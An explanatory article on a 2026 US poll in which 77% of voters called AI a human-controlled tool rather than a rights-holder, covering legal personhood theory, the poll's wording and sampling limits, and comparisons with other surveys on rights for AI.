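# The 2026 poll in which 77% of US voters rejected legal personhood for AI

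## What it would mean for an AI to be a legal person

Seventy-seven percent of registered US voters said artificial intelligence (AI) should "always be treated as a tool controlled by humans" and not as an entity entitled to legal rights, according to The Center Square's *Voters Split on Whether There's Enough AI Regulation, New Poll Finds*. The firm Noble Predictive Insights polled 2,585 people from June 1 to 4, 2026, for The Center Square, an American news service.

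The news service summed up the result as broad opposition to "legal rights or personhood" for AI. A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties of its own. Kurki, a legal scholar at the University of Helsinki, explains in the survey *Legal Personhood* (2023) that Western legal systems largely agree on who qualifies. Human beings qualify from birth and are called natural persons. Companies, universities and states also qualify, and these non-human legal persons are called juristic persons. American federal law follows the same pattern. Under the U.S. Code's *Words denoting number, gender, and so forth*, the word "person" in an Act of Congress covers corporations, partnerships and societies as well as individuals, unless the context indicates otherwise. But the immigration service's glossary, which Public.Law's *person* reproduces, limits the word to human beings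 and includes a warning that Congress defines it differently.

No AI system is a legal person anywhere, as *Law at the Speed of AI* noted in November 2026. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) found that every jurisdiction to rule on the matter classes AI systems as objects. In law, an object has no rights or duties, and any legal responsibility for harm it causes falls on a person.

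Chesterman (2026) argues in *From Slaves to Synths?* that most legal systems could make an AI a legal person today, though none is required to and none should yet. Utah ruled it out by statute in 2024. Some theorists go further and hold that anything becomes a legal person once the right authority declares it one. Kurki doubts this, because it is hard to see what a law would mean if it granted personhood to, for example, a sip of coffee taken on a particular afternoon in June 2022. For Kurki, an entity can be a legal person only if things can go well or badly for it. Sentient beings and organised groups pass that test, and AI systems are a possible further case. The same disagreement surrounds the Whanganui River, which a New Zealand statute treats as a legal person. Alexander and colleagues argue that the legal person there is really an organisation of human beings with duties towards the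 river.

### The parts of personhood

Lawyers have usually treated personhood as all or nothing. On the traditional view, an entity that holds any right, or can hold one, is a person, and everything else is a thing. This view fits history poorly. Enslaved people in the United States before the Civil War could not make enforceable contracts, yet the criminal law held them liable for crimes and let them appeal their convictions. Cruelty laws give animals protections that look much like rights, but hardly any lawyer concludes that animals are already legal persons.

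Kurki describes personhood as a bundle of separate parts, and an entity can have some without the others. Some parts require no ability to act, so a newborn can have them. These are protection of life, liberty and body, the capacity to own property, immunity from being owned, and standing, which is the right to bring a claim before a court. Other parts, such as making contracts without a representative and answering for crimes or damage, require an agent that understands what it is doing. Because no fixed number of parts makes a person, the theory draws no sharp line between persons and non-persons, and Kurki concedes that the traditional view is simpler.

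Take a house with a bad roof. Its owner dies, and the will names as heir an adult, a small child, a corporation, a dog or an AI agent, meaning a program that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision. The heir needs to own the house, hire a roofer, sue if the roof still leaks, and answer for the tile that falls on a passer-by. The heir may also need protection if somebody attacks it. American law gives roughly these results:

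| Part of personhood | Adult | Small child | Corporation | Dog | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owning the house | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, though some states allow a trust for a pet's benefit | No |
| Contracting with the roofer | Yes | Through a representative | Yes, through its officers | No | Can strike the deal, but only for someone else |
| Suing and being sued | Yes | Through a representative | Yes, in its own name | No | No |
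| Liability and punishment | Yes | Not in infancy; more with age | Yes, but no prison | No; the owner answers | No; the user or maker may answer |
| Protection from harm | Full | Full | Its property and some constitutional rights | Cruelty laws | None for its own sake |

A child can own a house as fully as an adult can, but someone else signs the roofing contract and conducts any lawsuit in the child's name. As children grow up, they acquire the active parts of legal personhood one by one, such as the powers to make contracts and to sue.

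A corporation's legal status comes close to an adult's. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, the *General Corporation Law* gives every corporation the power to own real estate, make contracts, incur liabilities and sue or be sued in its own name. The United States also grants corporations some constitutional rights, which most of Europe does not. The Supreme Court held in the 1880s that the guarantee of equal protection covers them, and in *Citizens United* it struck down limits on their campaign spending as a violation of free speech. But a corporation's status is insecure. Its owners can sell it or wind it up. In cases of fraud, a court can also disregard its separate status and hold the people behind it liable, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil.

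A dog is property. It cannot inherit a house, though Kurki counts the pet trust, in which an owner sets money aside for an animal, as one real part of personhood that some states already grant. If a dog bites someone, its owner pays. Cruelty laws exist for the dog's welfare, but Alexander and colleagues stress that the duties in them are legally owed to other people. The dog has no standing to enforce them.

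An AI agent could find the roofer, compare quotes and agree the price, and the contract would hold. The rule comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer. Under the Massachusetts version, the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. The parties to that contract are the people or companies that use the software. Hoffman, a law professor, says that whatever the agent did counts in law as the deployer's act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* is slightly more cautious about the newest shopping agents, concluding that they can "probably" bind the people who use them.

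The word "agent" is misleading here. In the common law, agency is a relationship between two persons, a principal and an agent who acts under the principal's control; *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) opens with that definition. An AI agent is not a legal person, and Chesterman compares it to a pen, whose slips bind the writer. If its work injures someone, the claim is against a human being or a company. For example, when a self-driving car crashes, courts divide the blame among the driver, the manufacturer and others in the supply chain.

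A legislature could give an AI one part of legal personhood without the rest, but some parts are of little use alone. Making an AI liable for damage achieves nothing if it has no money to pay with, so it would also need the right to own property, and once it owned property it would soon need the power to make contracts.

The extent of an AI's rights would also depend on which existing kind of legal person lawmakers used as a model. Alexander and colleagues point out that "giving rights" to an AI can mean two different things. One is to create a juristic person connected with the AI, much as people found a company. The state grants this person whatever rights suit the public and can withdraw them. The other is to recognise the AI itself as a person, as the law recognises a human being, with rights that the state may not remove at its convenience, including life, due process and freedom from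 slavery. They insist that corporate status is not an intermediate step towards human status, because the two rest on different grounds.

*How to Count AIs*, by two law professors and a philosopher (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), gives a detailed proposal for the corporate model. Its "algorithmic corporation" would hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Humans would own it and AI systems would run it. An act would count as the corporation's only if it had a secure digital certificate. If the corporation injured someone, it would pay from its own assets, and its human owners could also be responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. The scheme would not stop the owners from shutting down an AI system, whereas under the human model, deleting or selling the system could be a wrong against it. A voter who rejects "legal rights" for AI might be thinking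 of either model, or might have no specific arrangement in mind.

### Feeling, moral consideration and legal status

Public argument about rights for AI often starts from feelings. McCarthy's *Does AI Deserve Human Rights?*, a newspaper-style column from October 2026, begins with the remark that nobody can be cruel to a toaster, since inanimate objects feel no pain. This is a sensible point about cruelty, but it barely addresses the legal question, because whether something can feel pain is a separate question from whether it should have legal rights.

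Whether an AI can feel is a question of fact. Researchers use "sentient AI" to mean a real or imagined system that can feel, for example, pleasure or pain. *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, a study of public views on such systems, said that the AI of its day apparently could feel neither, but that scholars often expect sentient AI to be developed or at least think it possible.

Whether an AI deserves moral consideration is an ethical question about whether its interests should count for its own sake, whatever the law says. Many philosophers tie the answer to sentience, because they think a being's suffering matters no matter what the being is made of. But the facts alone do not settle the question. Kurki gives the example of two people who agree on all the science of plants, including that plants have no souls, and still disagree about whether anyone can wrong a plant.

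Whether the law should make an AI a person is a question about institutions, and people can answer it for moral or practical reasons. Chesterman distinguishes the moral case, based on what the entity deserves, from the practical case, based on convenience to everyone else, such as having a clear defendant to sue or a simpler way of doing business.

Practical reasons alone can be enough for legal personhood, as with corporations, which nobody thinks feel anything. Medieval monks could not own property, but their monasteries needed to, so Pope Innocent IV declared such bodies fictional persons. They could then hold assets, but the church could not excommunicate them, since that penalty made sense only for human beings. Later companies obtained legal personality for similarly practical reasons, so that a company could outlive its founders and investors could limit their potential losses. COHUBICOL's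 *Legal subject*, an entry in an academic glossary of law and computing, likens legal personhood to an avatar through which someone plays a role in the legal system, and adds that a legal person need not be a moral one.

Being able to feel does not make an animal a legal person. A dog can feel, most people think its pain matters, and the law protects it for that reason, but it is still not a legal person. In a 2014 case, a New York court refused to grant chimpanzees the legal rights of human beings because they cannot bear legal duties, and its decision did not depend on whether they could suffer.

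A voter may therefore be certain that AI feels nothing and still favour some form of AI personhood, or believe that AI might one day suffer but prefer to protect it with something like a cruelty law rather than personhood. Arbel and colleagues, for example, call the logic of their proposal "purely pragmatic" and say it does not depend on AI being conscious or sentient. Chesterman finds both the moral and the practical case for personhood too weak at present.

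### Why the question reached voters

For most of the history of computing, legal personhood for AI was a question for legal theorists. That changed when AI agents began doing things that people used to do for one another. By early 2026, as Arbel and colleagues recount, AI systems had planned and hosted live events and completed software tasks that take experts nearly five hours, making many decisions that no human reviewed. They had also become a kind of company for people. In the 1960s, users of Eliza, a simple program that played a therapist, often believed it understood them even after being told that it only rephrased their statements. Today's chatbots are far more fluent and widely used. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 90% of 1,690 American adults had heard of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and in a survey by CHRR at Ohio State University, 75% of Ohioans reported interacting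 with chatbots.

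## The Center Square poll: the question, the sample and the reliability of the figure

The 77% figure comes from the Voters' Voice Poll, a national survey that Noble Predictive Insights conducts every few months for The Center Square. The Center Square, a news service, describes the firm as nonpartisan. In a message to supporters after the August 2026 round, it said it asks voters which issues matter to them, writes about those issues and shares the stories with hundreds of other newsrooms.

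The June round covered Congress, President Trump, inflation and AI, among other subjects. The news service wrote full stories about three AI questions, on regulation, jobs and trust, with charts and breakdowns by age and party. It reported the result on legal rights in two sentences of text accompanying a video.

### What the voters were asked

Those two sentences only paraphrase the question. They leave out the list of answers, the share of voters who were not sure, and the figures for each party or age group. The Center Square wrote that voters wanted AI treated as a human-controlled tool "rather than" as something entitled to rights, which suggests that they chose between two statements. But Noble could instead have asked whether they agreed with a single statement. The difference matters because some people will agree with almost any statement in a survey.

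The other 23% of voters are harder to interpret than the 77%, because they presumably include both voters who chose legal rights for AI and voters who were not sure. In the same poll, 18% of voters were not sure about regulation, and at most about 4% were not sure about jobs, where the published answers add up to 96%. If the legal-rights question resembled the one on regulation, only about 5% of voters sided with rights for AI, which would make it a fringe position. If it resembled the one on jobs, about 19% did.

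The total also cannot show that the parties agree; that would require figures by party. Leaving weighting aside, if everyone who did not choose "tool" were a Democrat, the total would still be 77%, but only 41% of Democrats would have chosen "tool". Nothing suggests that this happened, and it would be a very odd result.

The stories on the other AI questions are a reason to be careful with paraphrases. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) reported that roughly 70% of Americans worried that AI could replace "their jobs". Further down, it gave a figure of 72% for people aged 65 and over, but described the worry as being about their own jobs or those of others in the community. Most people of that age have retired, so the second version is probably closer to what Noble asked. In April 2025 the same poll asked voters whether they worried about losing their own job to AI, and only 38% were very or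 somewhat worried, according to The Center Square's *Most Americans want government to regulate artificial intelligence*. A change of question might explain most of the large apparent rise from 38% to 70% in fourteen months.

The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), a story on AI as a source of news, reported that 57% of voters trusted it "not very much" or "not at all" for accurate and unbiased political information. It also reported that 39% of Republicans, 34% of Democrats and 28% of true independents (voters who lean towards neither major party when asked) trusted AI "a great deal". Those figures are very unlikely to be right, because only 43% of voters gave an answer other than the two distrustful ones, which would leave few voters who trusted AI a moderate amount or were unsure. The writer probably added two trusting answers together and labelled the total with the stronger one. Readers could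 not spot a similar mistake in the summary of the legal-rights question, because there are no other figures to compare it with.

### The poll's other results on AI

On each of the four AI questions with published results, the wary answer was the most common one, though its share ranged from 45% to 77%:

| Answer | All voters | Republicans | Democrats | Aged 18–29 | Aged 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
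| AI should always be a tool controlled by humans | 77% | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| At least somewhat concerned that AI will replace jobs | 70% | Not published | Not published | 66% | 72% |
| Little or no trust in AI for political information | 57% | Not published | Not published | 54% | 64% |
| Too little government regulation of AI | 45% | 37% | 53% | 37% | 55% |

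On regulation, 13% of voters said there was too much and 23% said the amount was about right. The Center Square (2026) also found that 50% of white voters said there was too little regulation, against 39% of Hispanic and 30% of Black voters. Women were the group most often unsure, at 23%. Mike Noble, who founded the polling firm, called the subject "a novelty among the electorate" and said many people had not made up their minds.

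Older voters were more wary than the youngest group on all three questions with figures by age. Noble attributed this to differences in experience with technology. The answers on legal rights may well follow the same pattern, but that is a guess.

Dislike of AI may explain part of the 77%, but the poll's other results limit how much. Noble, discussing the jobs result with The Center Square, said people turn very sceptical whenever AI comes up. But 77% chose "tool" and 57% distrusted AI for political information, so at least 20% of the sample chose "tool" without expressing distrust. By the same subtraction, at least 32% chose "tool" without saying there was too little regulation. A good part of the majority is therefore fairly relaxed about AI, or at least about how government handles it. These people may simply be describing what they use at work.

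### Who was in the sample

Noble polled registered voters. This group is narrower than American adults, although news stories often use the word "Americans", and wider than likely voters, the term The Center Square used in its message to supporters. Marquette Law School (2026) interviewed 1,514 adults in the same month, of whom 1,213 were registered and 827 were likely to vote. These figures suggest that about one in five adults was outside the group Noble set out to poll, and that roughly a third of registered voters did not count as likely voters.

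The published party breakdown appears to leave out 360 of the poll's 2,585 respondents. The June stories list 915 Republicans, 1,013 Democrats and 297 true independents, for a total of 2,225.

They are probably independents who lean towards one of the parties. Nothing published says so directly, but the other rounds of the poll make it likely. The Center Square's *Midterm elections poll shows tight congressional races* (2026) described the March sample as 952 Republicans, 934 Democrats and 773 independents, of whom 330 were true independents. Those three main groups add up exactly to the full sample. Rowland (2026), in *Poll*, gave the August sample in the same way, and it also adds up:

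| Round | Full sample | Republicans | Democrats | All independents | True independents | Independents who lean to a party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2,527 | 1,089 | 1,187 | 251 | 251 | Apparently counted with the parties |
| March 2026 | 2,659 | 952 | 934 | 773 | 330 | 443 |
| June 2026 | 2,585 | 915 | 1,013 | 657 (inferred) | 297 | 360 (inferred) |
| August 2026 | 2,533 | 930 | 930 | 673 | 330 | 343 |

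On this reading, the June stories listed only the true independents where they should have listed all the independents. The Center Square's *Poll spells disaster for Republicans in 2026 midterms* (2026) supports this. It reported that 39% of independents in the June poll would vote for a Democrat, compared with 20% of true independents, so the two groups cannot be the same people. The 360 respondents are therefore most likely missing because the stories described the sample imprecisely, and there is no sign that Noble dropped anyone from the results.

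The June sample also had 98 more Democrats than Republicans, while the March and August samples were almost evenly balanced. This imbalance matters very little for most questions about AI. On regulation, for example, the parties were 16 points apart, so moving four percent of the sample from the Democratic to the Republican side would change the total by about 0.6 of a point.

### How Noble found and counted its voters

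Noble reached people in two ways. The Center Square's *POLL* (2026), a June story about inflation, describes "opt-in online panel and text-to-web cell phone messages". An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to take online surveys, usually for small rewards. A polling firm invites members until it has enough answers from each group it needs. In a text-to-web survey, the firm texts people a link to the questionnaire. The story does not give the number of respondents from each method or the source of the phone numbers.

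Members of an opt-in panel choose to join it. This excludes voters who never sign up for surveys, and no one can work out how they differ from the people who do. In a poll about AI, this matters because people who fill in online questionnaires are probably more at ease with computers than the average voter. They may like AI more for that reason, or they may have seen more of its faults.

Other pollsters use random selection. A Democratic and a Republican firm direct the Fox News (2026) poll, which draws about 1,200 registered voters at random from a national voter list. Interviewers reach about three-quarters of them by telephone, and the rest answer online after receiving a text message. Marquette used a standing panel whose members the research company SSRS recruited through random samples, including samples of home addresses. Random selection lets the pollster start from a known population,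 which an opt-in panel does not, but problems remain because many people refuse to answer.

The pollster corrects the mix of people in the sample by weighting, which means counting some answers more than others. The Center Square described the procedure most fully for the April 2025 round. Noble weighted the Republicans, Democrats and true independents separately, matching each group to its national population. It also weighted by age, region, gender, education, and race and ethnicity. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), about Trump's ratings in March, describes the same weighting by party group more briefly. The June stories do not describe the weighting, but Noble probably used the same method.

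Suppose, for illustration, that people under 30 make up 15% of all Republican voters but only 10% of the Republicans who answered. Each young Republican then counts as 1.5 people and each older one as about 0.94, which gives the Republican group the right share of young people. Weighting each party separately is a sensible precaution because a sample can have the right number of young people overall but far too few young Republicans.

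Weighting can only correct for differences that the pollster measures. It works if the young Republicans on the panel think about AI like other young Republicans. But if the kind of young Republicans who join panels think about AI differently, counting each of them one and a half times makes the error larger.

### The margin of error

The published margin of error is plus or minus 1.93 points. A margin of error describes how far chance in drawing a random sample would move a result, 95 times in 100. For a percentage it is

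1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share giving the answer, written as a decimal, and n is the number of people. The 1.96 sets the range wide enough to cover 95 samples in 100.

For the legal-rights question, the proportion is 0.77 and the sample size is 2,585, so the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.77 × 0.23 / 2,585) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 points. If chance were the only source of error, the true figure would probably lie between about 75% and 79%. The published margin of 1.93 points is a little higher because pollsters usually quote the margin for an even split, where it is widest.

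Smaller groups have wider margins of error. At an even split, the margin is 3.2 points for the 915 Republicans, 3.1 for the 1,013 Democrats and 5.7 for the 297 true independents. The 16-point gap between the parties on regulation is far too large to be chance, but the four-point gap between true independents (41%) and Republicans (37%) could easily be.

Noble's margin of 1.93 points matches the formula's result for a plain random sample of 2,585 people, so it appears not to account for weighting. Weighting makes a sample less precise because some people's answers count for much more than others'. Pollsters can estimate the loss of precision by dividing the average of the squared weights by the square of the average weight. In the young Republicans example the result is 1.03, a trivial loss, but weighting for age, region, education and race together can make it much higher. The Texas Politics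 Project (2026), which polls in Texas through the online firm YouGov, publishes its margin both before and after weighting. For 1,200 registered voters in August, the margin was 2.83 points before weighting and 3.58 after. A plain random sample of about 750 people would give the same weighted margin.

If Noble's weighting had the same effect, the margin of error would grow from 1.6 to about 2 points for the 77% figure, and from 5.7 to about 7 for true independents. The real effect could be larger or smaller, but a majority this large would hardly be in doubt either way.

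A more serious limitation is that the formula assumes a random sample, and the panel members were not chosen at random. The Center Square promotes the poll's size as a way to "cut the noise". A large sample does reduce chance error, but it does not correct for self-selection. Adding panel members gives a more precise estimate of what panel members think, which may differ from what voters as a whole think.

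The poll is much stronger evidence that a majority of voters would choose "tool" than that exactly 77% would. If the kind of voters who answer such polls make up half the electorate, and 77% of them choose "tool" but only 67% of the other half would, the true figure is 72%. That would be a miss three times as large as the margin of error, and it is hard to rule out. For the true figure to fall to 50%, only 23% of the other half could choose "tool", and it is hard to see why people who avoid surveys would be so much keener on rights for machines.

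### Careless, false and machine-made answers

Some people in paid surveys click through without reading, and some lie about who they are to qualify. Pollsters try to catch the first group with attention checks, questions with an obvious right answer, such as an instruction to select the third option. AIPI, which also polls Americans about AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters over web panels the week after Noble's poll. *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that AIPI weighted respondents partly by whether they passed such checks. The poll's stated margin of error is 4.2 points, well above the 3.1 given by the formula for a simple random sample, presumably because it allows for the weighting. The June method statement for the Voters' Voice Poll does not mention attention checks, though Noble may have used them.

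The effect of bad answers depends on where they fall. Suppose voters had three answers to choose from (tool, legal rights, not sure) and some of them did not read the question. The table shows what the share choosing "tool" would be among people who did read it, given a published figure of 77%:

| Share of sample answering carelessly | If careless people clicked at random | If careless people all chose "tool" |
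|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 76% |
| 10% | 82% | 74% |
| 20% | 88% | 71% |

Random clicking lowers a large majority, so real support for the "tool" answer could be higher than 77%. Careless respondents would inflate the figure only if they favoured that answer, for instance because it came first in the list and Noble did not vary the order. Even then, more than half the sample would have to be careless before "tool" lost its majority among attentive voters.

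Careless answers can distort the figures for small groups much more than the total. If one person in ten clicked at random, each of the three answers would gain about 3.3 points from people who had not read the question. If true independents or young people were especially careless, their figures would be less reliable than the total. And if only 5% of the sample supported legal rights for AI, two-thirds of that support could be accidental. The poll is therefore a poor guide to how many Americans actively want rights for AI, even if Noble later publishes the number.

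AI-written answers are a newer problem. A program can take on an invented identity and fill in the questionnaire to collect the reward. Attention checks were designed to catch people who do not read the questions, but a language model reads all of them. Its answers would also be less scattered than random clicks. A hundred copies might all choose the same reasonable-sounding option, which on this question is surely that AI is a tool. That would inflate the 77%, as in the right-hand column of the table. The text-message part of the sample should be safer, provided that Noble chose the phone numbers itself, because a fraudster cannot easily volunteer for it.

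### Four ideas in one answer

The question is the other weakness of the 77% figure, and better sampling would not fix it. The answer most voters chose combines at least four ideas. "Always" covers every future system as well as today's chatbots. "Tool" describes what kind of thing AI is. "Controlled by humans" is about power and safety. The last part denies that AI is entitled to legal rights.

These ideas often go together, but they do not have to. Corporations and small children have legal rights while other people control them, and a dog is property, but the law protects it from cruelty. All three would be hard to place in a question that sets human control against legal rights.

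Voters who hold quite ordinary combinations of views therefore have no answer that fits:

| What a voter might think | Should humans stay in control? | Should the law give AI any rights or protection? | Answer that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is a machine and always will be | Yes | No | Tool |
| Humans must be in charge, but tormenting an AI that can feel should be a crime | Yes | Some protection | Neither |
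| AI is a tool now, and later systems may be different | Yes, for now | Not yet | Neither, because of "always" |
| An AI-run company should own property and pay for the damage it does, with human owners | Yes, through ownership | Yes, for practical reasons | Neither |
| AI should be free to do some jobs without supervision, but it has no rights | Not always | No | Neither |
| Advanced AI deserves rights and freedom | No | Yes | Legal rights |

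Most of the people in the middle rows would probably settle for "tool". Voters who care mainly about keeping AI under control have a strong reason to choose the only answer that mentions control, whatever they think about cruelty to machines. Some would say they were not sure, and few would pick the answer on legal rights, since it appears to give up human control. People with different views therefore probably chose "tool", and the 77% likely overstates the share of voters who would reject every form of legal protection for AI. Nobody can tell from this poll by how much.

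The word "entitled" narrows the other answer further, because being entitled to rights means deserving them. That leaves out the practical case for AI personhood, which is based on what is useful to people. A business lawyer who wanted AI systems to hold insurance and pay their own damages could honestly answer "tool".

Noble had some reason to ask the question this way. A poll on dozens of subjects has room for very few questions about the legal status of AI, and a choice between two plain descriptions is easier to answer than a question that comes with a page of definitions. It also shows which view people choose when they have to pick one. If voters had been deeply torn between seeing AI as a tool and seeing it as a possible holder of rights, the result would have been closer.

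The Voters' Voice Poll had bundled ideas about AI before, in April 2025, when it offered voters statements that each combined a belief with a policy. One statement, chosen by 33%, was that AI threatens humanity and the federal government must regulate the industry. Another 31% chose the statement that AI will eliminate many jobs but doesn't threaten humanity, and that the government must regulate it. The Center Square added the two figures and reported that 64% wanted regulation. But voters who thought AI was fairly harmless and still wanted ordinary rules for it, like those for cars or food, had no statement that matched their view.

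The June 2026 question on regulation was simpler, and only 45% said there was too little. The 19-point difference from the earlier 64% almost certainly doesn't reflect a fall in support for regulation, because the 23% who were content with the existing amount also accept some. Together the two groups make up 68%, close to the earlier figure.

The Center Square has pointed out how much a poll's result can depend on the question. Its August poll found that 49% of Democratic voters were concerned about the rise of socialism or communism. It told supporters that a CBS News poll in the same month found that 58% of Democrats viewed socialism positively, and added, "Both numbers are real." In the same way, one poll could easily find a large majority for treating AI as a tool, and another a large majority for a law against cruelty to AI that can feel.

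### From "legal rights" to "legal personhood"

As far as the paraphrase shows, voters were choosing between viewing AI as a tool and viewing it as an entity with legal rights. Personhood appeared only in The Center Square's summary, which mentioned it alongside legal rights. A headline saying that 77% of voters reject legal personhood for AI also omits the references to a tool and human control, and the word "always".

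The headline fairly describes the views of voters who chose "tool" because they firmly believe AI should never have any legal rights. That belief rules out nearly every version of AI personhood, whether or not the question used the term.

The headline does not describe every voter's view. Some who wanted to keep humans in control may have had no view on whether an AI system could own property through some kind of company, or whether an injured person should be able to sue it. The headline also leaves out the duties that come with legal personhood. Many people who dislike the idea of rights for AI might be glad to see an AI system made to pay for the harm it causes, which it could hardly do without some of the powers of a legal person. "Reject" is also a poor description of the answer, because choosing one description over another in an online survey takes a few seconds and is different from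 weighing up a proposal and turning it down.

To find out what voters think of AI personhood, pollsters would have to split the question into several. They could ask whether people should always be able to shut an AI system down, whether an AI-run business should be able to own property and be sued, and whether mistreating an AI should ever be a crime. They could then repeat the last question for an AI that can feel, as in some academic surveys.

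## Other surveys that asked about rights for AI

Researchers have already asked Americans several of these questions separately. They usually described a particular kind of AI, either very advanced or able to feel, and typically between a third and a half of people favoured giving it some legal right or protection. By comparison, only 23% of voters in The Center Square's poll did not choose the "tool" answer.

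In September 2025 the polling firm Verasight asked people which of several statements was closest to their view. According to Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights*, 38% said some very advanced AIs should have limited rights, such as protections and obligations. Another 8% thought advanced AIs should eventually have rights similar to those of humans, 34% said no AI should have legal rights however capable it was, and 20% were not sure.

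The 353 people in that group had all used an AI tool for mental-health or emotional support, so they do not represent the public and may well view AI more favorably than others do. With a margin of error of 6.8 points, limited rights and no rights were statistically tied. Still, the answer options probably affected the results. Verasight offered an option between human-like rights and none, and almost five times as many people chose it as chose human-like rights. Noble's voters apparently had no such option.

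### The AIMS survey: rights for an AI that can feel

The Sentience Institute, which studies public attitudes to AI and to animals, has repeated the same questions since 2021 in its AIMS survey. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) describes the first wave, in which 1,232 American adults were questioned in November and December 2021. About 37% supported legal rights for sentient AI. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus had predicted much less support.

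The Sentience Institute reported that support for legal rights was 38% in 2023, a one-point change from the earlier wave, even though ChatGPT had come out in between and made conversation with a fluent machine an everyday experience. Chance could easily produce a change that small in samples of this size.

Far more people accepted a moral duty than a legal one. In 2023, 71% agreed that sentient AIs "deserve to be treated with respect". In Britain, YouGov asked whether humans have a duty to treat well an AI that can think and learn like a person, and over half said humans had a great deal or a fair amount of responsibility to do so. Respect may be so much more popular than rights because it requires little of people and doesn't commit them to a law.

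The AIMS percentages slightly overstate support. The researchers count "somewhat agree" as agreement and leave out everyone who answered "no opinion", so the share of all adults who support legal rights for sentient AI must be somewhat below 38%. The agree-or-disagree format may also raise the percentages.

*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that support for a ban on developing sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in late 2024. The total rise of eight points is about twice what chance could easily explain. The institute has also published a figure of 69% for 2023, probably from a different sample, since it surveyed people twice that year.

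People can want to ban the development of sentient AI and still care how it is treated. If 71% think sentient AIs deserve respect and 69% would ban their development, then at least about 40% hold both views. Similarly, somebody might oppose breeding a new kind of animal for laboratory work and also insist that scientists treat any existing ones decently. Someone with both views about AI could easily choose "tool" on the poll's "tool" question to mean that AI ought to remain one.

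A minority thinks sentient AI already exists. In 2023, 20% said some AIs were already sentient and 10% said ChatGPT was. In 2024, 17% said sentient AI existed, 45% said it did not and 38% were not sure. The drop from 20% to 17% could be chance, but the figures show no sign that the belief was spreading quickly. Support for rights does not depend on that belief. Even if everyone who thought sentient AI existed in 2023 also wanted legal rights for it, they would make up only about half of the supporters. The rest must have been thinking about a future system or been unsure about present ones.

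The institute ran another wave of the survey in 2025, according to *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026), but the trends the institute published in February 2026 stop at 2024.

### A test of online samples

The 2024 wave also tested how results differed between two survey samples. Pauketat and colleagues asked the same questions of 1,099 adults from Ipsos and other large commercial panels and 1,510 adults from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. They matched the first group to the census on age, sex, region, race and ethnicity, education and income. For the second, they used Prolific's "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation.

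Prolific and Ipsos respondents gave significantly different answers to 82% of the questions. Among Prolific respondents, 57% supported the ban on sentient AI, nine points fewer than in the Ipsos sample. They also expressed less moral concern for AI. The Prolific group was more liberal and better educated, and 64% had conversed with a robot or an AI, compared with 29% of the Ipsos group.

Weighting could not remove most of the gap, because the researchers found that traits such as age, sex, politics and experience with AI explained only about 4% of the difference in moral concern. The rest came from something they had not measured. Weighting could fail in the same way for Noble's panel. Neither group in the comparison was a true random sample, so the results cannot show which was closer to the truth, though the Ipsos group matched the census on more traits.

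Two of the most detailed studies of rights for AI recruited members of the public through Prolific. If the 2024 gap also applied to these studies, they probably understate public sympathy for AI slightly.

### Personhood and standing

Martínez and Winter asked about legal personhood by name in a survey of 1,061 American adults, published in 2021 as *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*. The survey covered nine groups, including AI "capable of feeling pleasure and pain, assuming its existence". Participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how much their country's legal system protected each group's welfare and how much it should. They then judged which groups included at least some "persons" whom the law should protect, and which should be able to bring a lawsuit in at least some cases. For these two questions, they could reject, lean against, lean towards or accept each group, or give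 another answer such as "it depends". The last two columns of the table give the share who leaned towards or accepted each group.

| Group | Protection now (0–100) | Protection it should have (0–100) | Includes some "persons" | Should be able to sue in some cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the country | 62 | 94 | 91% | 91% |
| People outside the country | 39 | 68 | 80% | 71% |
| Unions | 50 | 68 | 75% | 82% |
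| The environment | 40 | 85 | 54% | 61% |
| Animals | 41 | 73 | 48% | 48% |
| People who will live in the next 100 years | 34 | 70 | 64% | 44% |
| People who will live later than that | 25 | 63 | 62% | 41% |
| Corporations | 80 | 48 | 54% | 67% |
| Sentient AI | 24 | 50 | 33% | 35% |

Sentient AI came last on personhood and on standing to sue. About two-thirds of participants said no, even though they only had to think that some sentient AI might be a person, or might be able to sue in some possible case. Animals did better on both questions, so the ability to feel was not enough to persuade most people.

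Survey answers about who or what is a "person" are hard to interpret. Corporations are legal persons in every American state, but only 54% of participants counted some of them as persons, the same share as for the environment. Even for people living in the country, 9% did not accept or lean towards the view that some of them are persons. Probably few of that 9% believed that no resident was a person, so some must have misread the question or objected to it. In a separate survey of more than 500 American law professors, just over 6% counted any artificially intelligent beings as persons under the law. Martínez and Winter suspect that lawyers and ordinary people understand the word "person" differently.

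The question about standing did not use the word "person". It asked about the right to bring a lawsuit, which most people understand, and support for giving sentient AI that right was almost the same, at 35%. Confusion about vocabulary therefore cannot be the main reason for the low figure.

Ratings of desired protection averaged 50, but respondents disagreed widely. The margin around that average implies that individual ratings typically lay about 31 points from it, slightly more than if they had been spread evenly from 0 to 100. Many respondents must have given very low ratings and many others very high ones.

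Martínez and Winter emphasise that people wanted about twice as much protection for sentient AI as they thought it had. This matches the data, but participants were guessing how the law currently treats something they had to imagine. The comparison with other groups is more informative. People wanted less protection for sentient AI than for any group except corporations, which they rated only two points lower.

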